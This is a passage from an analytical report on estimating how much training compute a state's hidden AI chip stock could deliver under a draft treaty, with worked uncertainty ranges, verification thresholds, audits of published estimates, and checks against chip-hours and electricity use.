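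The same gap can mislead analysts who are assessing a hidden stock. An analyst would have badly underestimated the fleet from V3's chip-hours alone. Someone who knew only the fleet's size and assumed that all of it trained one model for a year would have overestimated V3's chip-hours by a factor of more than 100.

### Counting reinforcement learning

A model's final run now usually includes reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model attempts a problem several times. A program or another model grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The updated model then repeats the cycle.

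For N active parameters (here N is not the number of chips), generating a token takes a forward pass, or about 2N operations. Updating the model on that token takes 6N, as in pretraining. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) therefore counts

reinforcement learning FLOP = 8 × parameters × generated tokens

Some methods also run each attempt through a fixed reference copy of the model to keep the new version from drifting too far from it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) includes this extra forward pass, which raises the factor from 8 to 10. If the developer discards some attempts before the update, the tokens in those attempts require only the 2N for generating them.

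Take a model with 100 billion parameters that tries a million problems 16 times each and writes 5,000 tokens per attempt. It generates 80 billion tokens, so

8 × (100 × 10^9) × (80 × 10^9) = 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP

This is about 5% of the compute for pretraining the same model on 2 trillion tokens, and almost two thirds of the 10^23 FLOP that the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow for post-training.

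Grading adds more compute if another model does it. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of language models, estimates compute with the European Commission's hardware-based method. In each reinforcement learning stage, 32 B200s were used only to grade answers, and *Thomson* counts them as a separate block of chips for the whole stage.

### Why generation is slow

A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all N active parameters from memory. At 16 bits per parameter, that is 2N bytes for 2N operations, or one operation per byte. If the chip works on B texts at once, it can use each parameter B times per read, which gives B operations per byte. An H100 needs about 295 operations per byte to reach its peak speed, so with 32 texts it reaches at most 32/295, or 11%, of that peak.

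Processing more texts at once would help, but the chip must also store and reread intermediate results for each text, and these grow with the text's length. Attempts also differ in length, so when most are finished, a few long ones may keep a chip occupied with almost no arithmetic to do.

Suppose generation runs at 5% of peak and updates at 30%. The chip-time per token is then proportional to 2/0.05 + 6/0.30 = 40 + 20 = 60, and overall utilization is 8/60, or 13%. Generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic but two thirds of the chip-time. In the example above, reinforcement learning adds 5% to the FLOP of pretraining but 12% to its chip-time.

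Published values for this utilization are mostly assumptions. Denain and Wu use 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. The 13% is within the first range but above the second, so it may be somewhat optimistic, particularly for a team with little experience running models efficiently.

### How much reinforcement learning developers do

Reinforcement learning's share of a model's training varies widely. The table gives it as a percentage of the training stages that each source counts.

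| Model | Share | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | 3.6% | Pretraining and reinforcement learning, in chip-hours |
| An Indian reasoning model (2026) | 1.4% | Further training of a base model, in chip-hours |
| A family of models with reasoning variants (2026) | 17% | The full pipeline except offline data generation, in chip-hours |
| Cursor's Composer 1.5 (2026) | over 50% | Pretraining and reinforcement learning, in compute |

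*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that R1-Zero used 100,000 H800-hours of reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3. SemiAnalysis attributes 18 months of progress in OpenAI's models entirely to post-training, since OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o.

The figure for the Indian model is low partly because it excludes tests, discarded runs and retries. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 chip-hours for the 40 steps of reinforcement learning that led to the released model. The 17% comes from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of energy use. It puts reinforcement learning at about 1.4 million chip-hours and finds that the chips generating attempts accounted for most of that time and most of the energy used.

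Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports the disclosure about Composer 1.5, a coding model, and concludes that post-training now takes more compute than pretraining at the leading laboratories. One coding model is weak evidence for that conclusion, but it does show that a developer can find a use for this much reinforcement learning.

To estimate u for the formula, an analyst can treat pretraining and reinforcement learning as parts of the same final run and average their utilization, weighted by chip-time. u falls from 30% to about 27% if reinforcement learning takes 17% of the run's chip-time, and to 22% if it takes half.

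If a project starts from a public model, its own chips may do only post-training, while the finished model also benefits from the compute that someone else spent on pretraining. Starting from DeepSeek-V3, for example, would add 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to the model's total training compute without using the hidden chips. An analyst should count that amount when judging how capable the model could be, but not when comparing the project with the draft treaty's post-training limit. At 13% of peak, 1,000 H100s would reach that limit in about nine days.

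### Would a secret project spend more on its final run?

A project that follows others can skip some experiments by using published recipes and datasets, training on the output of stronger models, or learning from others that a method works. MiniMax may be an example. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models, and MiniMax spent the largest share on final runs of the three companies. But Z.ai was also behind the leaders, and its share was close to OpenAI's, so Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. Epoch AI notes that both Chinese companies still spent much more on experiments than on final runs.

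These companies have reasons to experiment that a secret project may lack. They sell several products and must prepare for the next generation of models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If the compute in this formula is experimental compute, raising f from 0.1 to 0.8 slows the project's own software progress by about half, because experiments get 20% of the total instead of 90%. The final run gets eight times as much compute. Raising f this much is a poor choice for a company that expects to release models for years, but it could make sense for a state that wants one strong model soon.

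A state with a fixed stock of chips cannot rent more after a failed run, so the risk of failure lowers f. Public training recipes are usually written for uniform clusters of well-supported chips, so a project with Huawei chips, mixed hardware or several sites would also need test runs to find out whether its software works. If the project reserved enough chip-time to repeat the entire run, f could not exceed 0.5. Checkpoints make losing an entire run unlikely, though. If the project reserved only enough to repeat a quarter of the run and used all its other chip-time for the run itself, f would be 1/1.25, or 0.8.

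A state might also have done most of its experiments before an agreement began. It would not have to repeat them on the hidden chips, so f would be higher than for a project that starts from nothing.

### Values of f

A reasonable central value for the share of a secret project's chip-time that goes into its main model, including reinforcement learning, is 0.3, with 0.1 and 0.8 as low and high values. The low value fits a project that works like a commercial laboratory. The central value is higher than all three companies' shares because a secret project has fewer products and can copy more, but it still leaves most of the chip-time for tests, failures and data. This central value is a judgment, since nobody has published such a breakdown for a secret project. The high value assumes a proven recipe and very little new research, and suits a verifier who wants an upper bound.

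The table applies these values to the mixed stock of 51,000 H100e, running at a single site for a year at 30% utilization and 80% availability. It leaves out attrition and the lower utilization of reinforcement learning.

| f | Compute in the main model |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 0.3 | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 0.8 | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |

All three totals are again above the proposed ban at 10^25 FLOP and below the proposed bans at 10^27. A small f does almost nothing to rule out a breach of the strictest limit, 10^24 FLOP. The whole project would perform 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP in that year, so a single experiment that used 0.3% of the chip-time at the same utilization would exceed that limit.

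## Worked estimates with uncertainty

A state that runs 51,000 H100e for a year at a single site can perform about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. If it splits the stock among several sites and uses most of the chip-time for other work, it can train its main model with the equivalent of about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. An outsider's estimate of the second figure could easily be wrong by a factor of four in either direction, mainly because outsiders don't know how a secret project divides its chip-time.

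### One stock through every factor

In earlier examples, the 51,000 H100e were ready to train. Here, 51,000 H100e is the stock that the state acquired, so the calculation starts by subtracting chips that lack parts or power or need repairs.

| Step | Multiply by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips acquired | – | 51,000 H100e |
| Working share | 0.85 | 43,350 H100e |
| Peak throughput (P) | 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
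| Utilization (u) | 0.35 | 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Availability (a) | 0.90 | 1.35 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
| One year (T) | 3.15 × 10^7 seconds | 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Multi-site efficiency (e) | 0.6 | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Final-run share (f) | 0.3 | 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP |

Some of these values are generous. DeepSeek reached 35% utilization with V3, but the central value for a secret project was 30%. Availability of 90% is also high for a single cluster of this size, though reasonable if the chips are at several sites. The multi-site efficiency of 0.6 lies between the central values for ten sites and for several hundred. Attrition of 9% a year would lower the last result by another 4%, to 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

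If all the chips trained one model at a single site, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 21 hours, 10^25 in nine days and 10^26 in 12 weeks. Reaching 10^27 would take about 2.6 years, allowing for attrition. Even with 30% of the chips, a run would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than three days.

### Other stocks and durations

The next table uses the same values and 9% attrition. The stocks of 500,000 and 1.5 million H100e are the AI Futures Project's figures for a covert project. "All operations" is the total the chips perform, which is also the most that one model could get at a single site. "Main model" is the single-cluster equivalent with f = 0.3 and e = 0.6, except for the stock of 1,000 H100e, where e = 1 because all the chips are at one site.

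| Stock (H100e) | Compute in FLOP | Six months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | All operations | 4.1 × 10^24 | 8.0 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| | Main model | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| 51,000 | All operations | 2.1 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^26 |
| | Main model | 3.7 × 10^25 | 7.3 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 500,000 | All operations | 2.0 × 10^27 | 4.0 × 10^27 | 7.6 × 10^27 |
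| | Main model | 3.7 × 10^26 | 7.2 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| 1.5 million | All operations | 6.1 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^28 | 2.3 × 10^28 |
| | Main model | 1.1 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^27 | 4.1 × 10^27 |

The two largest stocks may contain many chips newer than Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Counting such chips in Epoch AI's H100e, which are based on 8-bit speed, could give more than twice the 16-bit count used here.

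A published estimate allows a rough check of the last row. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 GPT-4-scale training runs a month, and expected the Colossus 2 site in Memphis to more than double that number by the end of 2026. Twice Fairwater Atlanta's rate is 46 runs a month, or 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP a year at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP per run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100e in November 2026, and the table gives the same 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP for a stock of that size. The undivided stock of 51,000 H100e could do about 20 such runs in a year, fewer than Fairwater Atlanta could do in a month.

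### Comparison with the largest runs

Developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders can't be sure which training run is the largest. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites *New York Times* figures that put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra higher, at nearly 10^27 FLOP.

The number of chips makes the higher figure plausible. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to an article on a Japanese gaming site (ずんこ。, 2026, *AI「GPT-6 Astra」は10万基以上のNVIDIA製GPUでトレーニングされていた*). If these were B200s with the utilization and availability used here, 100,000 of them would take a little over five months to perform 10^27 FLOP. More chips or 8-bit training would shorten that time.

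After a year, the main model trained on 51,000 H100e would have used about a fourteenth as much training compute as GPT-6 Astra. That amount falls between the training compute of two Anthropic models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which Epoch AI estimates at 5 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Compute on that scale is no longer rare. Grok 3 became the first model above 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

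A state with the smallest stock, 1,000 hidden H100e, could give its main model about as much compute in a year as a training run launched by Marin, an open project. That would be more than twice the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, which comes to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the rule of six. Open Athena calls it the largest open and live training run in history.

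With 500,000 H100e, the main model's training compute after a year would be between that of Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, and with 1.5 million it would be about twice GPT-6 Astra's. But both stocks come from a scenario set in 2029. Without an agreement, if frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year for two more years, the largest runs would reach about 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP, more than ten times the main model's compute with the larger stock. If an agreement held back everyone else, the same hidden model would be much more important.

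### Combining the ranges

When an estimate is the product of seven or eight uncertain factors, it is better to combine their ranges on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying factors becomes adding their logarithms. Multiplying only the best guesses gives no indication of how far off the result could be. An analyst who multiplies all the low values and then all the high values does get a range, but an extremely wide one, since the factors are unlikely to be all low or all high at once.

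Suppose each factor has a 10% chance of being below its low value and a 10% chance of being above its high value, and its logarithm follows a normal distribution. If the factors are independent:

- The width of a factor's range is w = ln(high/low).
- The widths combine as W = √(w₁² + w₂² + …).
- The median of the result is the product of √(low × high) over all factors.
- The 80% interval runs from the median divided by e^(W/2) to the median multiplied by e^(W/2). In these two expressions, e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not multi-site efficiency.

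The next table applies this to a one-year project. The ranges for u, a and f come from the earlier sections. The range for the number of chips is a factor of two in each direction, about the same relative uncertainty as in Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips. The range for e covers layouts from a few sites to a few dozen, and the range for speed allows for disagreement about Huawei's chips and for some training in FP8.

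| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ low | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-run share (f) | 0.10 | 0.80 | 8.0 | 53% |
| Chips acquired (H100e) | 26,000 | 100,000 | 3.8 | 22% |
| Utilization (u) | 0.15 | 0.45 | 3.0 | 15% |
| Multi-site efficiency (e) | 0.40 | 0.90 | 2.3 | 8% |
| Speed relative to the 16-bit peak | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.3 | 1% |
| Availability (a) | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.3 | 1% |
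| Working share | 0.75 | 0.96 | 1.3 | 1% |
| Chip-time left after attrition | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.1 | 0.1% |

The median is 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, with an 80% interval from 1.2 × 10^25 to 2.1 × 10^26. This is lower than the 7.3 × 10^25 calculated earlier, mostly because that calculation assumed 35% utilization, which is well above the middle of the range. Setting every factor to its high value would give 1.1 × 10^27, but the chance of a result that high is only about 0.3%.

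The mean of the distribution is 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, almost twice the median, because a few very high outcomes raise it. An analyst who gives a "best estimate" should therefore say whether it is the mean or the median.

For a limit on training compute, the relevant figure is the number of operations the main run performs, without the deduction for e. Its median is 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The table shows the probability that each figure exceeds a given limit.

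| Limit in FLOP | Single-cluster equivalent above the limit | Operations performed above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10^25 | 93% | 98% |
| 10^26 | 27% | 43% |
| 10^27 | 0.4% | 1% |

These probabilities depend on ranges that are partly judgments, so the difference between 93% and 98% means little. But the project would almost certainly break the strictest limit and stay below the loosest one. Better information is likely to change the answer only at 10^26 FLOP.

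A normal distribution of logarithms has no upper limit, so this method gives f a 6% chance of exceeding 1, its maximum possible value. A simulation could avoid this error by drawing f, e and a from distributions that stop at 1. This would mainly lower the top of the interval.

### What to find out first

The final-run share, f, contributes more than half of the variance. If an analyst learned that f was between 0.2 and 0.4, the ratio of the top of the 80% interval to the bottom would fall from 17.6 to about 8. Knowing availability exactly would lower it only to 17.4. Evidence about the project's purpose, such as whether it is preparing one model or running a research programme, would therefore narrow the interval more than a precise failure rate would.

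The ranking depends on the question. A verifier who wants to know the most compute a hidden stock could deliver in a single run assumes a high f and sets e to 1. The number of chips then accounts for 56% of the remaining variance and utilization for 37%. If the analyst doesn't know when the project began, a range of 6 to 18 months for its length would contribute the same variance as utilization.

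### Factors that move together

The calculation treats the factors as independent, but several have common causes. An inexperienced team would probably get low utilization and lose more chip-time to failed runs, which lowers f. If the logarithms of u and f had a correlation of 0.5, the top of the interval would be about 26 times the bottom instead of 18. Other correlations narrow the interval. A larger stock probably needs more sites, which lowers e and offsets some of the gain from extra chips. A correlation of −0.5 between the number of chips and e would reduce the ratio to about 14.

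In its smuggling estimate, Epoch AI divided 2025 into three periods because a temporary ban on sales of the H20 had changed the market. It multiplied the estimates for all three periods by a shared random factor. If it had drawn a separate random value for each period, high and low draws would have partly cancelled out, and the total for the year would have seemed more certain than it was. For the same reason, an analyst should not draw ten independent utilization values for ten hidden sites that use the same software and the same kind of chips, because their utilization will be high or low together.

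The number of sites affects both training compute and the risk of detection. A single site for the example stock would need more than 40 MW, well above the minimum size that satellite images can reveal. Several hundred small sites would look ordinary, but e might be only 0.25, and they could require more staff and purchases. Suppose the two layouts are equally likely, with a detection hazard of 0.5 a year for the single-site layout and 0.2 a year for the layout with many small sites. After a year, 61% of the single-site projects and 82% of the others would still be secret. The average e among these undiscovered projects would be 0.57, compared with 0.63 among all projects at the start of the year.

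Drawing e and h separately ignores their shared dependence on the number of sites and would put the chance of an undiscovered single-site project at 36% instead of 30%. A simulation should therefore draw the number of sites first and then choose e, a and h to match. If many small sites turned out to be easier to find than one large one, separate draws would understate this chance instead.

### How many hidden chips a limit allows

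A verifier often needs to do the calculation backwards, from a limit and a deadline to the largest hidden stock that an agreement can tolerate:

chips acquired = C / (s × P × u × a × e × f × t)

Here s is the working share and t is the average time each working chip runs, in seconds, after attrition. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a one-year deadline and the values from the worked example, the answer is about 42,000 H100e. This calculation sets e to 1 because the limit counts operations.

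A cautious verifier would use the high values instead: every chip works, utilization is 54% with FP8, availability is 97%, f is 0.8 and no chips fail permanently. The table gives the stock, in H100e, that would just reach each limit.

| Limit in FLOP | Cautious, six months | Cautious, one year | Cautious, two years | Worked example, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 150 | 77 | 38 | 420 |
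| 10^25 | 1,500 | 770 | 380 | 4,200 |
| 10^26 | 15,000 | 7,700 | 3,800 | 42,000 |
| 10^27 | 150,000 | 77,000 | 38,000 | 420,000 |

The first row helps explain why the draft by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring for groups of more than 16 H100s. With the cautious values, five unmonitored groups of 16 training one model together could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year.

No inventory of the world's chips is likely to be accurate to within 77 H100e. If a verifier's records missed 0.1% of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, the gap would be 20,000 H100e. The verifier could then rule out a hidden run of 10^27 FLOP within two years, but not one of 10^26 FLOP within six months. If the percentage missed stayed the same, the gap would grow, since the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI.

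### Which end of the interval to use

A state considering a violation has a narrower interval than a verifier does, because it knows how many chips it has and can decide what share goes to the main run. Those are the two largest sources of uncertainty. With 51,000 H100e and f fixed at 0.3, the state's 80% interval for a one-year project runs from 2.6 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Overestimating is the worse error for the state, so it should plan around the lower figure, while a verifier should look at the upper end of its own interval.

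To have a 90% chance of training a model worth 10^26 FLOP in a single cluster within a year, the state needs about 200,000 H100e. A verifier who wants to be 90% sure that no hidden run performs 10^26 operations in the same time can tolerate only about 18,000 H100e. The cautious table gives a lower limit, 7,700, because it sets all the factors to their high values at once.

Between 18,000 and 200,000 H100e, neither the verifier can be confident that the limit is safe nor the state that it will get the model it wants. An agreement may still deter a violation in that range, though it can't rule one out. The range would be much narrower if the state were willing to give up most of its experiments, because with f at 0.8 it would need only about 74,000 H100e for the same 90% chance.

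## Common errors and how to check an estimate

Several common errors change an estimate of training compute by a factor of two or more. An analyst can catch most of them by working out the same total from other evidence, such as the chip-hours of a known run or a site's electricity use.

### Errors and their size

The table uses values from the earlier sections.

| Error | Example | Effect on the estimate |
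|---|---|---|
| Using a sparse peak figure | 1,979 TFLOPS for an H100 at 16 bits instead of 989 | 2 times too high |
| Mixing number formats | FP8 peak with a utilization typical of 16-bit training | 1.7 to 2.3 times too high |
| Counting every chip as an H100 | The mixed stock of 90,000 chips | 1.8 times too high (6.7 times for a stock of H20s) |
| Subtracting downtime twice | Beam's realized share multiplied by availability | 23% too low |
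| Reading faults as dead chips | Attrition of 9% a year instead of 3% | 3% too low over one year, 13% over five |
| Assuming all chips run from the first day | Steady delivery over a year | 2 times too high for that year (3.6 times if installation takes three months) |
| Treating operations at many sites as single-cluster compute | Ten sites, or several hundred | 1.3 or 4 times too high |
| Applying a commercial run length to a sealed stock | 8.6 months instead of 1.5 to 2.5 years | 2 to 3.5 times too low |
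| Treating a project's compute as one model's | Final-run share between 0.8 and 0.1 | 1.3 to 10 times too high |

The multi-site error affects estimates of how capable a model could be, but not comparisons with a limit on operations performed.

Errors in the factors multiply. An analyst who uses a sparse peak, assumes that every chip runs from the first day, and assigns all the compute to one model whose real share is 0.3 gets a first-year figure 13 times too high. Errors can also cancel. Using a sparse peak and a run length of 8.6 months instead of the correct 1.5 years gives almost the right total, so a plausible result is weak evidence that the inputs are correct.

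Simple rules prevent some of these errors. The draft by Scher and colleagues defines an H100-equivalent as 989 TFLOPS of dense 16-bit arithmetic. Multiplying that speed by the number of bits gives 15,824 (989 × 16). The H100's dense FP8 speed gives almost the same product (1,979 × 8), while its sparse 16-bit speed gives twice as much. For a stock that grows during a run, the European Commission tells developers to calculate compute separately for each period in which the number of chips is constant, then add up the results.

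### Audit: an "AI Manhattan Project"

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an article for Epoch AI, estimated how large a training run the United States could carry out by the end of 2027 if the government pooled the country's AI chips. They projected 27 million H100e and calculated that these would deliver about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. But at full 16-bit peak speed, without any losses, the chips would deliver only

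(27 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 2.3 × 10^29 FLOP

An assumption in a note to a parallel calculation based on spending explains most of the gap. Berg and Ho assume 40% utilization, then double the speed because the chips would train in FP8. This amounts to 80% of the 16-bit peak and gives 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP for 27 million H100e, which rounds to the 2 × 10^29 in the article's introduction. To reach 3 × 10^29, the chips would need 65% of their FP8 peak, and Berg and Ho give no reason to expect that.

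Even the lower figure is probably too high, because it combines a typical 16-bit utilization with the full doubling from FP8. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in FP8 and reached 35% of the 16-bit peak rather than 80%. At 35%, the 27 million H100e would deliver 8 × 10^28 FLOP. That is about 200 times the compute used for Grok 3, the largest model at the time, so it still supports the article's broad conclusion that such a project could greatly accelerate scaling. But a correction of this size could easily change the result of a comparison with a treaty limit.

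Comparing the total with another forecast would not have revealed the problem. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* had earlier paired 100 million H100e with a training run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP. At that ratio, 27 million H100e corresponds to 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is also more than those chips could do in 100 days at 16 bits. Epoch AI's forecast must therefore assume FP8, a longer run or both.

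The article's power estimate has a separate error. Berg and Ho put the project's demand at 7.4 GW, or 0.27 kW per H100e, but they seem to have multiplied the power by the 40% utilization listed in their assumptions. Without that step, the result would be 18.5 GW. A chip that delivers 40% of its peak arithmetic draws much more than 40% of its rated power. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports a draw of up to 8.4 kW during training on an eight-GPU H100 server rated at 10.2 kW. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) found that even demanding training jobs averaged no more than 76% of the rating.

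Using 76% instead of 40% raises the project's demand to 14 GW, well above the 8.8 GW of newly planned gas-fired capacity that Berg and Ho thought would be enough. A later Epoch AI estimate also points to a higher figure. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, chips equal to 15 million H100s needed more than 10 GW. At that rate, 27 million would need about 18 GW, though more efficient chips should lower this by 2027.

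An earlier version of Berg and Ho's article also gave New York City's yearly electricity use as 50,000 TWh instead of 50,000 GWh. The average power they derived from it, 5.7 GW, was correct, so the thousandfold unit error did not affect the comparison.

### Audit: 1,981 years on 16 chips

A forum comment argues that the draft by Scher and colleagues is too strict in limiting unmonitored sites to 16 H100s. It calculates how long such a site would need, at 50% utilization, to match the largest known training run:

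(5 × 10^26) / (0.5 × 16 × 10^15) ≈ 6.25 × 10^10 seconds, or 1,981 years

The comment proposes a limit of 64 H100s instead. If training methods became ten times as efficient, a site of that size would need about 50 years to produce an equally good model.

The arithmetic is right, but it considers only one small site. A thousand such sites would perform the same number of operations in two years. They would produce a weaker model than a single cluster could, but Rahman's simulations show that even two such sites together could exceed 10^24 FLOP within two years.

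The comparison with the largest known run also favors the comment's case, because the draft would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. At 50% utilization, a site with 16 H100s would reach that limit in four years, and a site with 64 would reach it in one. Training in FP8 would shorten both times.

A tenfold improvement in methods is also a small allowance for 50 years, because it would take only about two years at the historical rate of about threefold a year. Scher and colleagues point out that at this rate, the cluster size that inspectors need to monitor would shrink to a third each year. This is one of their reasons for restricting research as well as chips.

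### Checking against known runs and token counts

The quickest check is to compare the estimate's FLOP per chip-hour with that of a training run whose chip-hours are public. The published figures for Llama 3.1 405B come to 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per H100-hour. DeepSeek-V3 comes to about the same, and Beam to 0.5 × 10^18 per H100e-hour. The worked example in the previous section assumes 1.1 × 10^18. Berg and Ho's 3 × 10^29 FLOP would require 4.6 × 10^18, almost four times the Llama rate.

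This check covers peak speed, utilization and downtime together, but not the number of chips or the share of their time spent on one model.

Token counts test whether a project could make sensible use of the compute. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the rule of six becomes

C = 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters²

A run of 10^26 FLOP suits a dense model with about 0.9 trillion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens. Developers of open models already train on that much text. A run of 3 × 10^29 FLOP would suit 50 trillion parameters and 1,000 trillion tokens, almost 30 times the largest training set among the European Commission's examples. A developer could still attempt such a run by repeating data, generating more of it or choosing a different balance between parameters and tokens, but chips might not be the main constraint.

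If the finished model becomes available, its performance can help check the estimate. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could infer training compute from benchmark scores, because performance tends to improve predictably with compute. Better methods and data also raise scores, so this would give only a rough figure for a secret project whose methods are unknown. For declared models, Erben and colleagues recommend comparing the compute estimated from hardware with the compute estimated from parameters, and treating a more than tenfold difference as evidence of a violation.

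### Checking against electricity use

Electricity records can show whether a site used enough energy for the claimed amount of training. At 30% utilization, 10^25 FLOP takes

10^25 / (0.3 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 9.4 million H100-hours

At 76% of the server's rating, each H100 accounts for about 0.97 kW. If cooling and other equipment add 10%, the 10^25 FLOP run uses about 10 GWh. It would use 7 GWh at 45% utilization and 20 GWh at 15%, if power draw stayed the same. A site that used 1 GWh in total is therefore very unlikely to have trained a model with 10^25 FLOP on H100s, though it could have reached 10^24.

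The power needed per H100e depends on the generation of chips. Epoch AI pairs OpenAI's 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 with 103,000 H100e, and its 1.9 GW two years later with 1.7 million, so the power per H100e fell from 1.9 to 1.1 kW. Applying the 2023 ratio to the 2025 power capacity would underestimate the stock by more than 40%. However, these ratios are not independent evidence, because Epoch AI derived the chip counts from the power figures.

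Estimates improve when measurements of the servers are available. Newkirk and colleagues built a model that predicts an H100 server's power draw from its rate of arithmetic. The model's average error was 11.4%, compared with 27% to 37% for estimates based on rated power. They tested it on ordinary training jobs whose operators had no reason to mislead anyone.

Estimating operations from energy use is harder. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that the energy per operation on an A100 varied twofold within 16-bit arithmetic and about 13-fold across number formats, so a power meter alone constrains compute only weakly. Electricity use is more useful for rejecting an estimate that is far too high than for choosing between two plausible ones.

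### Measuring workloads directly

Inspectors with access to a site can try to measure operations as they happen. Baker and colleagues describe one approach, which multiplies the energy the chips use by the operations they perform per unit of energy. The second number is hard to determine because it changes with temperature, wear and the type of work.

An experiment on two V100s gives an idea of the accuracy. The researcher ran 88 small training workloads and used software to count their operations exactly. Two thirds of the workloads served to calibrate the estimator, which then predicted the totals for the rest. In its simplest version, the estimate was

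operations = (energy above idle − fixed overhead) / energy per operation

The median error was 12.9%. Adding data on memory activity and traffic between the chips raised it to 15.1%, while a small neural network that used all the data lowered it to 10.4%. The researcher then altered the workloads to mislead the estimator. Under the most effective strategy, the median error rose to about 25%, and the worst single estimate was 41% too low. The neural network was the easiest version to mislead, even though it was the most accurate on ordinary workloads.

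These errors are small compared with the fourfold uncertainty in either direction for a hidden project. But the test used only two old chips, 16-bit training, and the chips' own power sensors, which a treaty inspector might not be able to trust. The same person designed the estimator and the attempts to defeat it. Clusters with thousands of newer chips could give quite different results.

Other researchers try to identify the type of workload rather than count its operations. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter outside the chips can detect synchronous training hidden within a declared inference workload, and that avoiding detection takes a lot of extra compute. Such a meter could help inspectors at a declared facility check whether chips that supposedly serve users are training a model. At a secret site, a meter installed after discovery would measure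 only later work, so inspectors would need logs or electricity records to estimate the training already done.

Measured operations may also legitimately exceed the declared total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP in which the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25 because they recompute intermediate results to save memory. The European Commission lets developers leave this recomputation out of the total they declare. An inspector who did not adjust for it could accuse an honest developer of hiding a third of its work.

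### A checklist for reading an estimate

1. Divide the total by the H100e and the hours of training. A result far above 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per H100e-hour needs an explanation.
2. Check that the peak speed is dense, and that it matches the number format behind the utilization figure and the H100e count.
3. Find out whether utilization already includes downtime.
4. Look for the date when the chips started working, not the date of sale.
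5. Ask whether the length of the run fits a state with a fixed stock of chips or a company that can buy new ones.
6. See whether the total covers one model or the whole project.
7. Make sure that the total and the limit count the same operations, particularly for training at several sites.
8. Check whether the headline figure is a median, a mean or a worst case.
9. Recalculate the total from at least one piece of evidence that the original estimate did not use.
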